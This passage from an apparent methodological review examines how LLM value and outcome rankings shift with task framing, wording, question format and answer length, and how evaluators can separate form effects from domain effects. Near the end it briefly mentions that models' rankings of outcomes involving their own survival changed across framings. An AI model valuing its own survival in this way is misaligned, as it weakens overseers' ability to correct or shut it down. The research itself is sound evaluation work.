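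The correlations within categories, averaged over the models and pairs of framings, ranged from 0.88 for human life to 0.96 for world events and AI powers. Trhlik and colleagues write that fine-grained rankings "collapse" where they have no objective basis, which seems too strong for most of their data but fits a few cases better. Qwen's two most different rankings of the human life outcomes correlated at 0.42. Claude's two most different money rankings correlated at 0.60, because Claude ranked debts higher when writing for Reddit.

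### Exchange rates between outcomes

Two framings can also produce the same ranking but differ in how much more one outcome is worth than another. To measure this, Trhlik and colleagues set the score of "no change" to zero in every framing and divided one outcome's score by another's to get an exchange rate. If preventing a death scores 3 and receiving $1 million scores 1.5, the exchange rate is 2. If the money's score falls to 0.6 in another framing, the rate rises to 5, which is 2.5 times as high.

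For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five framings was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure is an average over the models, whose own medians ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The typical difference between two framings was a factor of 1.55. The exchange rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

Ratios become unstable when the score in the denominator is close to zero. If receiving $1 scores 0.20 in one framing and 0.05 in another, every exchange rate with $1 in the denominator quadruples, although a change of 0.15 would probably affect few choices. Scores are also anchored to "no change", so a framing that makes the status quo less attractive will alter every ratio. Reporting changes in the gaps between scores avoids both problems.

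### Comparing task framing with wording and randomness

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that task framing matters far more than paraphrasing or temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. They tested this only in the country experiment and only on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Task framing | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
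| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The result for temperature is what chance alone would produce at the 5% level. But these rates of significant results don't measure how large the changes were. A small change in very consistent answers can be significant when a larger change in noisy answers is not.

The two measures can give very different results, as they do in the experiment with 50 outcomes. Trhlik and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most sensitive model and Llama 3.1 8B the least, because 33% of Claude's rank changes were significant, compared with 12% of Llama's. But the average change was almost the same, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Some of Llama's movement is probably noise, and Claude's exchange rates did vary more. Claude may well be the more sensitive of the two, but the significance rates alone exaggerate the difference.

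The study's appendix gives some effect sizes for Llama 3.3 70B. On the taste questions, rewording changed the difference in rank between northern and southern countries by an average of 0.15 places. Switching from one task framing to another changed it by an average of 0.88 places, about six times as much. Most of this comes from the vlog framing. Among the other four, the average is 0.30 places, only twice the effect of rewording.

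The rewording was also mild. For example, "You are writing a reddit post" became "You are composing a reddit post". Kishore warns against relying on paraphrases this similar. Libert and colleagues used more varied ones, which could almost completely reverse a model's choices. So task framing matters more than swapping a verb, but a thorough rewrite could matter more than task framing.

Letting the model reason before it answers may increase the effect of framing. When Qwen3 30B chose between the 50 outcomes without reasoning, the average correlation between framings rose from 0.95 to 0.98, and the median factor for exchange rates fell from 2.33 to 1.36. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between countries without reasoning, the number of significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, but the gap between the neutral and vlog framings fell from 2.0 places to 1.0. The researchers suggest that the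 answers became more consistent, which made smaller differences easier to detect.

### Whose preferences the answers express

A model that writes a vlog script is writing words for somebody else to speak, so when it then chooses between receiving $1 million and saving 100 elephants, it may be predicting what a vlogger would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects, but they point out that the choices depend on the framing either way.

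That is a good answer for a company that only wants to predict choices. For measuring value priorities, it raises the same problem as a scenario that favors one option, because a model's choices can change even when its priorities stay the same.

Even a small hint about whose view to express could have a large effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study of opposed value pairs, models argued for one side of a conflict in the role of a stakeholder, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. On a scale from 1 to 6, the judge model rated a value 2.46 points higher on average when the role favoured it than when the role opposed it. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat one value as supreme, that value ranked first in all 20 tests, even when it normally came last.

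*LLMs Contain Multitudes* ranks countries and outcomes, not values such as honesty and autonomy, and it includes no medical or legal framings. It gives good reason to expect that a value ranking depends on the task, but it doesn't estimate how much.

### Abstract ratings and concrete conflicts

The form of the question can matter even when the model has no specific task. Zhang and colleagues compared how ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, answered a standard questionnaire for Schwartz's values with how they responded to concrete conflicts between values. The questionnaire describes people who care about particular things, such as equal treatment for everyone, and asks for a rating of each. GPT-4o rated both sets of answers on a six-point scale, and the researchers subtracted averages so that each score showed a value's standing relative to the others.

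Tradition gained 0.78 points and benevolence 0.64 between the questionnaire and the conflicts, and both rose in all ten models. Self-direction gained 0.65 points and rose in eight models. Conformity lost 0.99 points and power 0.38, and each fell in nine models. Universalism lost 0.53 points and fell in eight. Zhang and colleagues describe these changes as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities.

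The pattern is consistent, but the form of the question is not the only possible cause. The questionnaire presents each value on its own, while the conflicts pair tradition only with self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and universalism only with power and achievement. A value's score can therefore depend on which values it is paired with and on the plots of a few templates. Comparing abstract and concrete versions of the *same* value pairs would better isolate the effect of the question's form.

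Zhang and colleagues made a smaller change when they added pressure to the conflicts. They told the models that delay would cause a systemic failure and demanded an immediate, binding choice. Security then gained 0.58 points and hedonism lost 0.47, in all ten models. Conformity rose by 0.33 and tradition fell by 0.54, both reversing their earlier shifts. Lee also found that urgent decisions favoured security in PRISM, which makes the security result more credible. An evaluator who demands an immediate answer in medicine but allows discussion in business could easily mistake the effect of pressure for a domain effect.

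### Stated rankings and chosen actions

Chiu and colleagues found that models' stated rankings predicted their choices poorly. *Mind the Gap* examines how much of that mismatch comes from forcing models to pick a side. It tests 24 models on the same 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers got each model's stated ranking by asking which of two values it preferred in the abstract, and its revealed ranking by asking which action it would choose in a dilemma. They also tried versions in which the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends".

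| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher for most models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This is probably because models often have no clear preference between two abstract values, so forcing them to choose adds arbitrary picks to the stated ranking. When neutral answers were allowed, models gave them in 48% to 100% of these comparisons.

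The low agreement in the last row doesn't show that the models' stated and revealed values conflict, because the researchers excluded neutral answers and some models gave almost nothing else. If a model answers "depends" in 95% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 choices remain to rank 16 values, and they may come from an unusual set of dilemmas. Abstention is especially likely to distort comparisons between domains. If a model abstains in most medical dilemmas but few business ones, its medical ranking would be based only on cases that were easy for it. Evaluators should therefore report how often a model abstains in each domain.

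Wang and colleagues use "revealed" more strictly, only for choices that models have to act on, as in their experiment with tasks. The dilemmas don't meet this definition because they are hypothetical and the model faces no consequences for its answer. Nobody seems to have compared value rankings between domains in this stricter sense.

### Multiple choice, conversation and long answers

Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, compared how models prioritize values in multiple-choice questions and in open-ended replies, which are closer to ordinary use. Their tool, ConflictScope, takes any set of values and generates scenarios in which two of them conflict. For the open-ended test, a language model writes a message from a user in that situation, and the tool infers a ranking from the tested model's replies. Models supported protective values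 such as harmlessness less, and personal values such as the user's autonomy more, in open-ended replies than in multiple choice.

A multiple-choice test may therefore make a model look more protective than it is in conversation.

Open answers are harder to score, because someone has to judge which value each one favours. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dilemmas, argues that either-or questions oversimplify value conflicts and hide a model's reasoning. It also notes that annotators often disagree about open answers, so it maps those answers back to a multiple-choice format. If annotators are less reliable with conversations than with option letters, or if they are biased, part of the measured shift will come from their scoring.

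The length of an answer also matters. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the short form, a model chose one of two actions in each of the 1,360 everyday dilemmas introduced earlier. In the long form, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred most. The researchers scored each of 301 values by how early it appeared.

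The short and long forms gave only weakly correlated scores. Models that had gone through *alignment*, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, were somewhat more consistent. The correlation is hard to interpret because the two forms measure different things. The short form records the action a model chose, which shows which value it favored. The long form records which arguments came early, and a model may give an argument early because it is the most obvious one.

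Comparing long answers of different lengths avoids this difficulty because the scoring method stays the same. Scores from 5 arguments still matched those from 10 or 20 rather poorly, while scores from 10 and 20 matched each other better. The models were also less consistent on 63 survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation than on everyday dilemmas. The effect of answer length may therefore differ between domains, and if so, a single correction wouldn't work for all of them. However, the models are small and old by current standards, and some of the 301 scores probably rest on very few dilemmas.

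### Separating the form from the domain

The simplest precaution is to use the same task framing, answer format and answer length in every domain. Form then can't explain any difference between domains. But the result may apply only to the form used.

A more informative approach is to cross the form with the domain. In the four-value example, safety leads autonomy by 0.1 in medicine and 2.1 in business. Suppose that the medical figure came from open conversation and the business figure from multiple choice, and that the evaluator then fills in the two missing combinations:

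| Safety's lead over autonomy | Multiple choice | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Business | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The lead is 1.2 larger in business than in medicine, whichever form the evaluator uses. It is 0.8 smaller in conversation than in multiple choice, in both domains. The original comparison combined these two effects, so its reported domain effect was 2.0.

In real results, the domain effect may differ between multiple choice and conversation. If the lead in business conversations were 2.5 instead of 1.3, the domain effect would be 1.2 in multiple choice and 2.4 in conversation, and the evaluator would have to report each separately.

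In a multilevel model, this takes two more sets of deviations. The gap between values $i$ and $j$ in domain $d$ and form $f$ becomes

$$(g_i - g_j) + (\delta_{id} - \delta_{jd}) + (\phi_{if} - \phi_{jf}) + (\omega_{idf} - \omega_{jdf})$$

Here $\phi$ is how far a value's score in one form departs from its global score, and $\omega$ is any further departure that occurs only in one combination of domain and form. Without these terms, a study that uses only one form will include any effects specific to that form in the global ordering.

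Trhlik and colleagues did a similar decomposition in a smaller experiment. Nine models wrote texts on 100 topics in the five framings, and automatic classifiers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. On average, differences between models accounted for 40% of the variance in the average scores, differences between framings for another 40%, and combinations of the two for 20%. But the underlying differences were tiny, with a median of 0.3 percentage points from a reference text. A factor can explain a large share of the variance even when the total variance is small, so evaluators should also report the total.

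Crossing every scenario with five task framings would raise the seven-domain design from 3,150 prompts to 15,750, but it would require no new scenarios. An evaluator with a smaller budget could use two very different forms, or cross only the value pairs that matter most. As with domains, a handful of forms is too few to estimate precisely how much forms vary in general.

The neutral prompt should count as one of these forms, because leaving out the task doesn't reveal a model's underlying preferences. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, the neutral framing was the second most unusual of the five, after the Reddit post. A bare question resembles some real use, such as a quick query in a chat window, but a ranking based on it may not describe the model's choices when it drafts reports.

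Telling the model which ranking to follow does not reliably remove these differences. Liu and colleagues found that a detailed value ordering in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, improved agreement with a target ranking by 14%. But when *Mind the Gap* gave models their own stated rankings as instructions, the models' choices often matched those rankings less closely, including for every Claude model it tested. One possible reason is that 16 values are too many to follow at once.

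### When the broad order is enough

For some purposes, a correlation of 0.96 is high enough, and it doesn't matter whether a model ranks dolphins above elephants. An evaluator who wants to rule out gross misjudgements, such as a model that prefers receiving money to preventing a nuclear war, can probably rely on a ranking from one framing. So can a company whose decisions depend on values that are far apart in the ranking.

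The larger the gap between two values, the less likely their order is to reverse when the task changes. Suppose a new task framing reduces the lead of one value over another by 0.5 in log-odds. If the lead was 2, the model will choose the first value 82% of the time instead of 88%, and the order will stay the same. If the lead was 0.3, the rate will fall from 57% to 45%, and the order will reverse.

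The broad order is not enough to infer exchange rates, choices between closely ranked values or trade-offs within a category, such as whose life to save. It is also a weak basis for safety claims about a model's own survival, since the order of those outcomes changed in some framings. A bank that will use a model only to answer customers' questions about loans can test it in that kind of conversation instead of finding out how the ranking would change in a vlog.
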